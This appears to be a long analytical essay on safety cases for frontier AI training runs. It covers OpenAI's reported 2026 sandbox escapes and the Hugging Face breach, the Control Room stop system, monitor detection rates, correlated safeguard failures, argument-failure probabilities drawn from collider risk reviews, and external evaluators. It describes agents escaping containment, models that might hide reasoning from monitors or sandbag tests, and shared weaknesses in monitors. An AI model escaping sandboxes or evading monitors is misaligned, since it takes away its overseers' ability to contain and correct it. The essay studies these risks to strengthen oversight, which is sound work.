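The guidelines also cover how a company decides. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, they include dissents in the form of pre-mortems, in which people imagine that the run has gone badly and explain how. Through these dissents, reviewers learn of reasons the safety argument might fail from people who know the system well and might otherwise not share their doubts, though a dissent doesn't make any of the three claims more likely to be true.

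Several senior managers then review the safety case. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, says a research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist should each be able to veto the run. The managers responsible for the run should also be held accountable, including in their performance reviews, for the safety case and the response to any incident. That gives them a reason to be careful, though a research lead presumably also has a strong interest in finishing the model. Mowshowitz would extend the veto to the board and technical staff, so that the decision doesn't rest with one level of management.

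The monitoring claim depends on developers being able to pause the run, since an alert prevents nothing if the run continues. OpenAI wants a run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. Pausing may not be enough if the model has already produced training data for other models or graded their work. Developers should be able to trace everything that used a misaligned model's output, so that they can undo its effects.

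Mowshowitz would also count an attempt as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up. If a sandbox stops 99 attempts in 100, a developer that records only escapes loses 99% of its evidence about whether the model tries to escape.

Finally, OpenAI asks for a complete account of residual risk, the risk that remains after all safeguards and arguments. Mowshowitz says he continues "to worry about the enumeration pattern". A list of every risk people can think of can still be incomplete, and a manager who signs off on a long list may feel surer than the list justifies. He thinks following all the guidelines would be a great improvement, but still not a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

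### The July breach

OpenAI's own experience in July 2026 illustrates the problem with lists. Agents that the company was testing for hacking ability escaped from their sandbox and later broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI wrongly assumed that the sandbox would hold and that it knew which of its activities most needed monitoring. It had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and frontier reinforcement-learning runs, which it considered the riskiest, and had not monitored every evaluation that used tools. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* reports that the breach began in an evaluation where the monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running.

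The evaluations that developers run to gather evidence for safety arguments may need safety arguments of their own. For example, a test of hacking ability gives a capable model tools and a reason to attack something. Every argument based on a safety margin requires testing checkpoints during the run, and those tests may need a safety argument too.

Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from producing output in research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided which workloads could safely resume, considering each one separately. Safety cases usually start by assuming that an activity is unsafe, and OpenAI did the same here.

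### The August hold

On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. On 18 August, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller runs.

OpenAI delayed an expensive run, although no safeguard had failed, because it decided that it did not yet have enough support for the premises of its safety argument. This is the clearest example from 2026 of a safety argument affecting a training run before the run began.

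Smaller runs support some of those premises better than others. If the small run and the large one use the same sandbox, a fault found during one run also affects the other. But the large run is meant to produce a more capable model, so a sandbox that contained the smaller run's model might not contain the new one. Evidence about alignment from the small run applies to the large one only if the continuity premise is true.

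Even if behaviour didn't change, the large run would contain many more episodes. If the smaller runs had 50,000 episodes and no escape attempts, the rule of three would still allow up to about 600 attempts in a run of 10 million episodes, and the sandbox would have to withstand them all.

### The September incident

OpenAI had spent the weeks after July isolating its research systems from the internet, but the incident of 20 September showed that the isolation was incomplete. As in July, the model tried to do something it should not have done, and containment failed.

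This time, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, Business Today reports. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff were confused about whether it should have. Somebody shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

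OpenAI had published a rule for such cases in August. After an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they established within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If the September alert was of this kind, the run continued for about five times as long as the rule allowed. The automatic pause in the later guidelines might not have helped, because it applies when nobody acknowledges an alert, and in September somebody acknowledged it almost at once.

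OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, and that the pause was its second in three months.

In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. The software that runs a model must check with Control Room before the model produces output. Once a job is ordered to stop, the model can continue for at most 35 seconds. The check happens outside the job's own code, so stopping a job doesn't require the researchers or the model to cooperate. If Control Room breaks down, models cannot produce output until it is working again, though at the time of the announcement this applied only to frontier research.

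*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) says that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. The safety case is therefore a condition for running the job. Software can check that somebody has approved the case, but not that its argument is sound.

Control Room fixes the part of the response that failed in September, and detection is now the slowest step. With the September timings and an immediate decision to stop, a model would have a little under 19 minutes before it was stopped. OpenAI is working to reduce the 35 seconds to zero, but that would shorten the total time by only about 3%. In 19 minutes, 1,000 copies of the model running at once could do about 310 hours of work in total.

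The system also covers only models that run through it. OpenAI says it constantly checks for models running outside Control Room, but the argument, like any control argument, also requires the weights to be secure.

### How good is the monitoring?

OpenAI also reports that it replayed the recorded activity from July through its expanded monitoring system, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. In the original incident, the agents breached Hugging Face more than 30 hours after that point.

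This suggests that monitoring could have prevented the worst of the July incident. But the replay tested the system on the same incident that had led OpenAI to expand it. The recorded agents also couldn't react to being watched, whereas live ones might hide their reasoning or act faster. Diario TI adds that OpenAI ran the replay itself and that nobody has published an independent check.

The September alert is better evidence because the incident was new and the model was live, but it is one success. A system that catches only 5% of escapes has a 5% chance of catching any given one, so one success can't rule out a detection rate that low with 95% confidence. Even if we count the replay as a fair second trial, two successes out of two are compatible with a rate of about 22%. To show with the same confidence that monitors catch at least 99% of escapes, a developer would need them to catch 299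 out of 299.

Developers can't learn from real incidents how often monitors catch escapes, partly because the escapes that monitors miss may never be recorded. The developer has to stage escapes with a red team instead, and the resulting estimate is only as good as the team's imitation of what a real model would do.

### Are the safeguards independent?

OpenAI calls its approach defence in depth. If one layer of protection fails, others should still prevent the harm or limit it. Suppose alignment, containment and monitoring each fail 1% of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together one time in a million:

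0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

Now suppose that a shared cause defeats all three layers once in a thousand times. The chance of complete failure is then about one in a thousand, which is a thousand times higher than if the layers failed independently. Each layer may still fail only 1% of the time overall, with the shared cause responsible for a tenth of its failures, so testing each layer separately would give the same results in both cases.

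A fourth layer would not help if the shared cause defeated it too. Making the existing layers better against ordinary failures would not help either, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause.

A developer can look for shared causes of failure by testing each layer after another has already failed. If the layers were independent, monitors would miss 1% of the escapes that get past containment. With the shared cause, they would miss about 11%. If the model had tried to escape and got past containment, monitoring would fail about 93% of the time. A red team measures the failure rate needed for the safety case if it starts outside the sandbox and uses only methods that could really have got it there.

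The three layers of protection in the July incident seem to have failed for a shared reason. The model was not aligned well enough to stay within its limits, the sandbox did not contain it, and the monitors were off. An evaluation of hacking ability is unusually hard on all three layers. It encourages the model to attack and puts the most strain on the sandbox, and OpenAI had not listed it among the workloads it considered most dangerous. Multiplying the layers' average failure rates would have badly understated the risk there.

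In September, by contrast, the monitors still worked when containment failed. Since July, OpenAI had extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that used tools, for models above a certain capability level. This is some evidence that the layers had become more independent.

Other shared causes of failure are still possible. A more capable model may be better both at escaping and at avoiding the monitors. OpenAI also expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, and sees this as a way for the safeguards to improve along with the models. But if the model being trained, the monitor and the red team all learned from similar data, they may miss the same problems, much as two teams of programmers can misread the same requirement.

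David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI until 2026, thinks the problem is broader than any particular safeguard. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he thinks OpenAI reacts to problems instead of anticipating them, and that AI companies have much less redundancy and rigour than nuclear power or aviation. The sequence of events supports him, since OpenAI widened its monitoring after the July breach and announced a reliable way to stop jobs after the September one. Aviation and nuclear power also learned much from accidents, but Robinson argues that an irreversible loss of control over AI would do far more harm than any single meltdown.

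### How the argument changes after training

On 18 November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI described how its safeguards fit together from training to release. It now counts four layers: sandboxing, monitoring, alignment and, as a separate layer, safeguards that block particular actions. OpenAI says it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" during training, so it depends mainly on sandboxing and monitoring.

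OpenAI has also concluded that frontier models should train with no live internet access. It places each model in a sandbox with restricted privileges, inside a virtual machine, in a cluster cut off from the internet. Teams of its strongest models continually try to break out or to communicate with agents they should be isolated from.

OpenAI's argument for the run itself is almost entirely a control argument. It is more cautious than the September guidelines, which call alignment training the first line of defence. OpenAI had good reason to rely less on alignment, because it had just held back GPT-6.1 Astra over worsening behaviour.

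Once training ends, employees start using the model for practical work, and it may gain access to the internet and to the company's messages and code. OpenAI says that alignment and system-level controls become more important as access widens. But the model has acted only in closed environments until then, so the company must rely more on the model's good behaviour before anyone has observed it in these new conditions.

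OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every environment, so the company relies on proxies. One of its studies examined models that often reason about whether they are being tested and for what. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what most people would fear. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in use. These results are reassuring about those tests, but obeying warnings may reveal little about how a model would behave if it had a real chance to escape.

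During a run, OpenAI also tracks how often its monitors flag misaligned behaviour at each stage of training, and uses this to help decide whether to continue. A rising rate is a clear reason to investigate, but a fall from 40 flags per 100,000 episodes to 10 is harder to interpret, because the model may be behaving better or may have become harder to catch. The company therefore evaluates monitorability, which is how reliably monitors can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

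### Outside assessors

Until November, OpenAI was mostly judging its own arguments. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to assess alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that a team of six from Apollo will work inside the company for four months and test four claims:

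1. Training did not reward subversion, meaning covert action against the developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests and red teams do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while staff were using them.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

The claim about detection is last on the list but has to come first logically, because a lack of observed attempts means little without it. The claim about training is the most useful for planning another run, because it concerns both the existing model and the process that will produce the next one.

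Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but cannot ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions. In September, Sam Altman promised outsiders the same access as employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but says that their access falls short of that promise.

### Anthropic's delay

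Anthropic postponed pretraining of new advanced models from November 2026 to January 2027. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that the delay was six weeks and that the company said no safety incident prompted it.

OpenAI's pauses stopped models that were already using tools. A model in pretraining has no tools, so a developer gains little immediate safety by postponing pretraining. The delay does give the developer more time before there are new weights to steal and a new model that staff want to use. Six weeks is enough to finish some tests or strengthen a sandbox, but the delay supports a safety argument only if the developer uses it for work of that kind.

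OpenAI says that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it decided to pause without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. It wants common standards partly so that companies that take more precautions do not fall behind.

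## How much should an argument count if it may itself be wrong?

The developer in the three-month example put the total chance of catastrophe at 0.06%. That figure is right only if the argument behind it is sound. The developer may have missed a route to harm, used monitoring results from the wrong model or made an arithmetic error. No argument can fully account for the chance that it is wrong, so anyone who relies on one has to add that chance separately.

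### What a one-in-a-billion estimate is worth

The sum takes one line, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg show in *Probing the Improbable* (2008). Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A mean that the argument is sound. The argument is either sound or unsound, so the chance of catastrophe is the total of those two cases:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, and it is the only one of these numbers that a safety argument supplies. Suppose a report puts it at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is unsound, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is, then

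P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

The risk is about one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong, so lowering the report's estimate from one in a billion to one in a trillion would make no practical difference. Ord and colleagues use a milder example, in which both unknown numbers are one in a thousand, and still get about one in a million.

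P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is unsound, is the hardest number to estimate. An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, so this is roughly the probability a well-informed person would have assigned to the catastrophe without seeing the argument. The estimate is needed even when an argument claims that catastrophe is impossible. When Bethe said this about igniting the atmosphere, he was in effect setting P(X|A) to zero, which doesn't change the other term in the sum, P(X|not A)P(not A).

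When a report claims a risk of one in a billion, a mistake is more likely to have made the estimate too low than too high, because almost any other value is higher. With ordinary estimates, a mistake could just as easily have made the report too pessimistic. The chance that the argument is wrong also matters much less when the claimed risk is large, since it might change 10% to 10.001%.

AI developers claim nothing like one in a billion, but their arguments are also much more likely to fail than a physicist's. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the three-month argument is unsound and a 5% chance of catastrophe if it is (both numbers are invented):

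0.0006 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0055

That is more than five times the developer's limit of 0.1%. To stay within the limit, the developer would need to reduce the chance of argument failure to about 0.8%.

Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument may also be wrong. Even if there were a 90% chance that readers should take reports at face value, the remaining 10% chance would raise an estimate of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

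### Theory, model and calculation

To estimate the chance of argument failure, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculation. The theory is the general background knowledge, such as the law of gravity. The model applies the theory to a particular case, for example by deciding which planets matter to an asteroid's path. The calculation derives a number from the model. A theory or model only has to be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the question.

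Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age was a failure of theory. He calculated from the planet's heat loss that it was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay produces heat. The Castle Bravo nuclear test was a failure of the model, because the bomb's designers understood the nuclear physics but left out an important reaction. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a failure of calculation, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.

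Mistakes are common even when lives are at stake. Studies suggest that hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1–2% of the time. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. A widely used search routine in the Java programming language had a bug that nobody noticed for nine years because it appeared only with very large lists.

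Ord and colleagues use retractions to estimate how often papers have serious flaws. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in a large medical database, but one statistical analysis estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this estimate as a minimum for the rate of serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted.

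These rates are only a rough guide to safety arguments. Most rounding errors don't affect a paper's conclusion, so someone who counts every slip as a failed argument should also use a much lower chance of catastrophe after a failure. None of these studies measured how often a mistake is large enough to hide a real danger, which is the rate that matters here.

The division is still useful because it shows where checking would help. The chance that an argument is sound is

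P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

For an AI safety argument, these probabilities might be 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, which gives about a 15% chance that the argument fails. Even if repeated checks made the calculation certain to be right, that chance would still be above 14%, because most of the doubt is about the theory, such as the premise that small changes in training produce small changes in behaviour.

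### The first collider reviews

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York smashes gold nuclei together. Before it began operating, some people worried that it might destroy the Earth. The most discussed danger was a "killer strangelet", a speck of matter containing strange quarks, which ordinary matter lacks. Kent (2000), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, lists the conditions for such a disaster. Strange matter would have to be stable, some pieces of it would need a negative charge, and the collider would have to be able to make one. That piece would then have to survive being slowed down and fuse with ordinary nuclei, growing until it had consumed the planet.

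Physicists generally found the theoretical arguments against the first three of these conditions convincing. But a review by Wit Busza and three other physicists and an analysis by Arnon Dar and two colleagues also gave limits on the risk based on observation.

Both used the cosmic-ray argument. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some are heavy nuclei. They have been hitting the Moon for 4.5 billion years, so if such collisions produced destructive strangelets, the Moon should be gone. This argument doesn't seem to need a theory of strange matter, because the collisions have already happened many times.

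However, the natural collisions differ from those in a collider. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, whatever it produces keeps moving fast and might break up before it can do any harm, whereas a collider's head-on beams can leave a strangelet almost at rest. Dar and colleagues therefore considered cosmic rays that hit each other in space. They argued that magnetic fields would slow any strangelets, newly forming stars would absorb them, and the stars would then explode, so astronomers would see more such explosions than they do. This argument avoids the problem of speed but takes about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, which is over a million times the yearly risk that the analysis allowed.

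Busza and colleagues derived several limits from the Moon's survival, depending on how strangelets form. Kent turned the results into expected deaths by multiplying them by a world population of 6 billion. (His paper gives the figures of 120 and 60,000; the others follow in the same way.)

| Analysis | Highest risk over RHIC's ten years | Expected deaths at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Busza and colleagues, most favourable assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
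| Dar and colleagues, main result | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Busza and colleagues, intermediate assumptions | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Busza and colleagues, least favourable assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

These are upper limits, and Kent stresses that the true risk could be zero. He objects to the physicists calling the limits reassuring. In the first version of their paper, Busza and colleagues said that their worst limit, about 1 in 10,000, left "a comfortable margin of error". Dar and colleagues wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But their limit of 2 in 100 million per decade adds up to one expected catastrophe over that period, so it allowed a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

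Here the physicists misjudged what their number meant, a kind of mistake that the division into theory, model and calculation leaves out. A safety case can fail in the same way at its last step, when someone wrongly decides that a correct figure is low enough.

Busza and colleagues withdrew the reassuring remarks after Kent criticised them. In their revised review, they say that the theoretical arguments are sufficient by themselves, and accept that some pessimistic assumptions would invalidate the limits from observation. As Kent understood it, the US government had authorised the collider partly on the basis of the original version. He knew of no attempt to get a new authorisation, and in April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the original version.

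### How later reviews answered

Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out another gap after RHIC had been running for five years. People can only live on a planet that has survived, so even if planets were often destroyed, the remaining observers would find their own intact. The Earth's survival is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom allowed for this with a model of when planets form, and concluded that the risk from accelerators was below one in a trillion per year.

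The argument people had relied on was therefore flawed, but the corrected limit was lower than Dar and colleagues' limit of 2 in a billion per year. This illustrates why P(not A) and P(X|not A) must be distinguished. The episode is evidence that experts miss flaws in important safety arguments, but it gives no reason to think colliders are dangerous.

The next dispute was over whether black holes produced at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) could be dangerous. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano responded in 2008 with three arguments, the second and third each designed to hold even if the one before it is wrong.

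1. Several different physical theories imply that a tiny black hole would evaporate almost at once.
2. If it did not, it would probably keep its electric charge. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago, so the Earth's survival would be good evidence that they are harmless.
3. If it neither evaporated nor kept its charge, it would either take longer than the planet's natural lifetime to consume the Earth, or consume white dwarfs and neutron stars so quickly that the old ones astronomers observe could not exist.

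Ord and colleagues considered the combined argument much stronger than any one part, since a critic who doubts that black holes evaporate still has to explain why old stars have survived. But they did not think the LHC report should settle the question, because nobody had estimated how likely the whole argument was to fail or how dangerous the collider would be if it did.

### Was the report written to find out or to reassure?

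In *LA-602 vs RHIC Review* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky compared the RHIC review with LA-602, the 1946 report on igniting the atmosphere. He judged that LA-602 came from curiosity about whether a bomb could ignite the air, whereas the RHIC review was public relations. LA-602 ends by admitting a distant possibility of error and recommending more work. Yudkowsky thought no modern physicist could write such an ending, because admitting any risk would threaten the whole field's funding. He concluded that only a report written for scientists and kept secret from the public for fifty years could be honest.

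The first half of this argument is more convincing than the second. People who want a particular answer tend to stop looking for mistakes once they get it, so a report written to reassure is more likely to contain a hidden flaw. Kent, too, thought such reports might look like attempts to support a conclusion already reached.

Secrecy would remove public pressure but not the authors' own wish to continue. It would also have kept the RHIC arguments from Kent, Tegmark and Bostrom, who found the flaws in them. And LA-602 may have been frank for another reason. The first bombs had already exploded, and the military was not going to cancel its programme over a distant possibility, so the paper's authors had little to lose.

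An AI company that writes a safety case for its own training run has a strong interest in concluding that the run is safe, and the method itself may add to the bias. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* notes that writing a safety case forces researchers to state their assumptions and consider rare failures, but that asking people to argue for safety may encourage them to defend a conclusion instead of assessing the risk. Joshua Clymer, quoted there, expects most of the benefit to come from clearer thinking. Both effects are plausible, and the bias is easier to prevent if someone else has the job of attacking the argument.

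### Rating confidence in a safety case

Safety engineers usually begin with a diagram of the argument. In goal structuring notation, which Clymer and colleagues use for AI, the main claim is at the top, for example that a training run will not cause a catastrophe. Lines connect it to narrower claims below, through boxes that explain how these together support the claim above, and then to evidence such as test results. A reviewer can then point to the exact step they disagree with.

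The diagram helps only if it includes the reasoning. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence. Nobody could test every novel attack, so the template should include an argument linking the test results to the claim, and that argument is the part most worth examining.

The next step is to look for defeaters, or reasons for doubt, in every claim and every line of the diagram. For example, if the red team used an older model, the developer can repeat the trials with a recent checkpoint, lower its figure for the monitors, or record the doubt as unresolved.

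Managers often want a number as well. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to provide one for an inability argument about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that makes searching for defeaters a central part of building the case. They found it hard to put numbers on confidence, but the attempt improved the safety case itself. That seems right, because comparing numbers can reveal that one reviewer has 95% confidence in a claim and another has 40%, which gives them a specific disagreement to discuss.

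Where no data exist, the numbers have to come from judgement. The Delphi method makes that judgement more disciplined. Experts give their estimates and reasons separately, read an anonymous summary of all the responses, and revise their answers over several rounds. This stops the most senior person from setting the figure. Barrett and colleagues propose a version in which language models play all the experts, which makes the procedure easy to repeat and inspect. But it can also give the same wrong answer each time. Ten copies of one model learned from the same data, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten people with different training. It is weaker still if the copies are judging a model like themselves.

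### Why multiplying the probabilities misleads

The debate safety case by Buhl and colleagues needs all four of its main claims to be true. If a reviewer gives each claim a 90% chance and treats them as independent, the chance that all four are true is about 66%.

Multiplying the four probabilities is correct only if the claims are independent. But the claims that the agent is good at debate and that it stays honest both assume that training finds the best strategies. If one shared assumption were the only source of doubt about all four claims, they would be true or false together, and the chance that all of them are true would be 90%. If no two of them could fail together, the chance would be only 60%. The four individual probabilities aren't enough to narrow this range.

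When a safety case needs every one of its claims to be true, and the claims share an assumption, multiplying their probabilities gives too low a probability that the case holds. A developer that wants a cautious estimate can add up the chances that each claim is wrong. If four claims each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that the case fails is at most 40%.

When a developer needs only one of several arguments to succeed, multiplying their chances of failure understates the risk if the arguments can fail for the same reason. If three arguments each have a 10% chance of failing, multiplying gives a one in a thousand chance that all three fail. But if all three assume that the model did not deliberately do badly in tests, and there is a 5% chance that it did, the chance that all three fail is at least 5%.

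A reviewer should therefore add the shared assumption to the diagram as a separate claim and estimate the probability of the other claims assuming it is true. This takes more work than multiplying four numbers, but it usually shows that most of the doubt comes from one or two claims.

### Does safety engineering carry over to AI?

Researchers who propose safety cases for AI point to the success of safety cases in aviation and nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues reply that this record supports the proposal only if AI researchers also adopt the practices that produced it. Engineers use the term "paper safety" for an argument written at the end of development to confirm what a company has already decided.

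These practices begin before anyone writes a safety argument. Engineers list the hazards, or possible sources of harm, and keep a log of what they have done about each. They try to remove a hazard before adding protection against it. For example, a developer worried about biological weapons would first consider what goes into the training data, and only then how to make the model refuse requests. Engineers also name a person who is responsible for accepting the remaining risk. The safety case then describes this work and is updated until the system is retired.

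Feakins and colleagues also object to dividing the case into parts, such as a separate safety case for pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. This criticism would be fair if a developer treated a harmless run as proof that its product was safe. But whoever decides whether to start the run needs an argument about the run. Dividing the case does little harm if the developer records what each part passes on to the next, for instance that the pretraining case does not cover who may use the weights afterwards.

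Clymer and colleagues suggested reviewing risk cases, documents that argue a system is unsafe, alongside safety cases. Feakins and colleagues are less persuasive when they object that the idea began as a replacement for safety cases and that authorities including Britain's Ministry of Defence rejected it. AI researchers should know that history, but a company that wants its model to be safe still needs people to argue the other side. Ord and colleagues similarly recommend that a team of critics and a team of neutral experts answer each other over several rounds.

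In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Austin Long (2026) doubts that borrowing safety assurance methods better would be enough. Long is a doctoral student in the University of York's safety assurance community, where Feakins and colleagues also work, and he agrees that assurance should begin with development. But he argues that anyone who applies the methods to a highly capable AI system immediately meets unsolved scientific problems in agent foundations, the theory of what agents and their goals are.

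According to Long, engineers normally start assurance by drawing a boundary around the system to separate what they are responsible for from its environment. They overlook some risks if the boundary is too tight, and have to answer for things they can't control if it is too wide. They then state the conditions in which the system is meant to work, usually considering only its intended use and leaving out deliberate attacks.

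Each of these steps is harder for a reinforcement-learning run. It isn't obvious whether the system is the network, the network with its tools and saved notes, or a thousand copies that can exchange messages. The model can also create conditions that nobody listed, as OpenAI's agents did when they left their sandbox in July. Leaving out attacks makes sense for a bridge or a pump, which has no aims of its own, but in a training run the model itself may be the attacker. Nobody can reliably determine its aims from its weights.

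How serious this is depends on the kind of safety argument. For a control argument, a developer can draw the boundary around a building and its cables, treat everything the model does as a possible attack, and use ordinary engineering and security methods on the rest. Feakins and colleagues are right that developers should already be doing this well. A trustworthiness argument needs answers to the questions Long raises, and careful documentation cannot provide them.

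### What another argument adds

If two arguments for the same conclusion each have an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in 10,000. Producing a single argument that reliable would be far harder. Ord and colleagues make this point in reply to the complaint that no argument can be certain. Some doubt always remains, but a second argument can make it small compared with the stakes.

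Multiple arguments must rest on different grounds to protect against an error in one of them. Repeating a calculation with new software protects against a bug, but not against a reaction that the calculation leaves out. Giddings and Mangano did better when they assessed the risk of black holes from particle colliders, because the theory of black hole evaporation and the age of neutron stars have little in common.

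A developer could try to do the same by supporting a control argument with a trustworthiness argument. The two arguments start from different premises, but both may depend on tests of the same checkpoint. If the model recognises the tests and hides its abilities, the developer will overestimate both how well the sandbox holds and how well the model behaves. An argument based on a hardware limit on outgoing traffic would add more support, because it doesn't depend on testing the model.

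### What outside reviewers add

Review makes an argument less likely to fail by finding its flaws. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a safety case contains a serious flaw, and a reviewer would find it 70% of the time. If the reviewer finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to about 3%. If a second independent reviewer also finds nothing, it falls to about 1%, and after a third, to about 0.3%. The developer in the three-month example, who needed the chance of failure to be at most 0.8%, would need three reviews that found nothing.

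This calculation assumes that each reviewer might catch what the others missed. If a fifth of the possible flaws are ones that nobody in the field would recognise, as no physicist of Kelvin's time could have recognised radioactive heating, then more reviews can't reduce the chance of a flaw below about 2%.

It also assumes that reviewers can see what they need. Outsiders have mostly tested models through an external connection shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. The alternative is an embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators get roughly the same access as an employee.

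*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the early results as encouraging but limited. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents and found several vulnerabilities unknown to the company. Since one person could find these in three weeks, a safety case that relied on those monitors had a substantial chance of being wrong. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

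Charnock and colleagues want assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every three months. Evaluators would get any information they asked for unless the developer gave a specific reason to refuse, and the developer would publish which recommendations it planned to follow. Continuous access matters for a training run because somebody may change a network setting in the sixth week, after evaluators have reviewed the plan.

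Reviewers also need to be free to report what they find. In the example above, a reviewer who finds 70% of flaws but reports only half of them, for fear of losing the next contract, lowers the chance of a serious flaw from 10% only to just under 7%, rather than to 3%. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, note that many assessors are small organisations that may depend on money from the companies they assess. They cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud at Enron, the energy company it was supposed to be auditing, while earning millions from it in consulting fees. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that AI evaluators still work without uniform rules and have much less power than the companies.

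*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an AI Evaluator Forum letter signed by more than 100 researchers and others, says that AI companies should not own or govern the organisations that assess them, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings. It also asks companies to admit several organisations with different expertise and to let them say publicly where their conclusions differ. These disagreements help estimate the chance that a safety argument is wrong. If three capable teams read the same safety case and one thinks it is unsound, the developer can hardly claim that this chance is below 1%.

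Even an independent reviewer with full access can check only what people know how to check. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative about settings other than the ones tested. A reviewer can tell a developer that its safety argument depends on extrapolating beyond those settings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising assessments around this kind of work, with evaluators trying to verify or falsify the developer's specific safety claims. If no theory supports the extrapolation, the reviewer can report that but cannot supply the missing theory.

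## How small must the remaining risk be?

In the three-month example, the total risk was about 0.55% after allowing for the chance that the developer's argument was wrong. Reviewers who all accept that figure can still disagree about whether to start the run, because it doesn't account for how many people a catastrophe would kill, what the run would achieve, or whether the developer could achieve the same thing more safely.

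### Compton's threshold

The best-known limit is three in a million. Arthur Compton would reportedly have stopped the bomb project if the chance of destroying the world had been higher than that. The figure comes from a March 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. She wrote that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

It is hard to see how anyone could have calculated this figure. Kent points out that LA-602 gives no probability and no results from which to derive one. When he asked Bethe about it in 2000, Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Bethe had also said in his 1991 interview that Compton had never seen the calculations.

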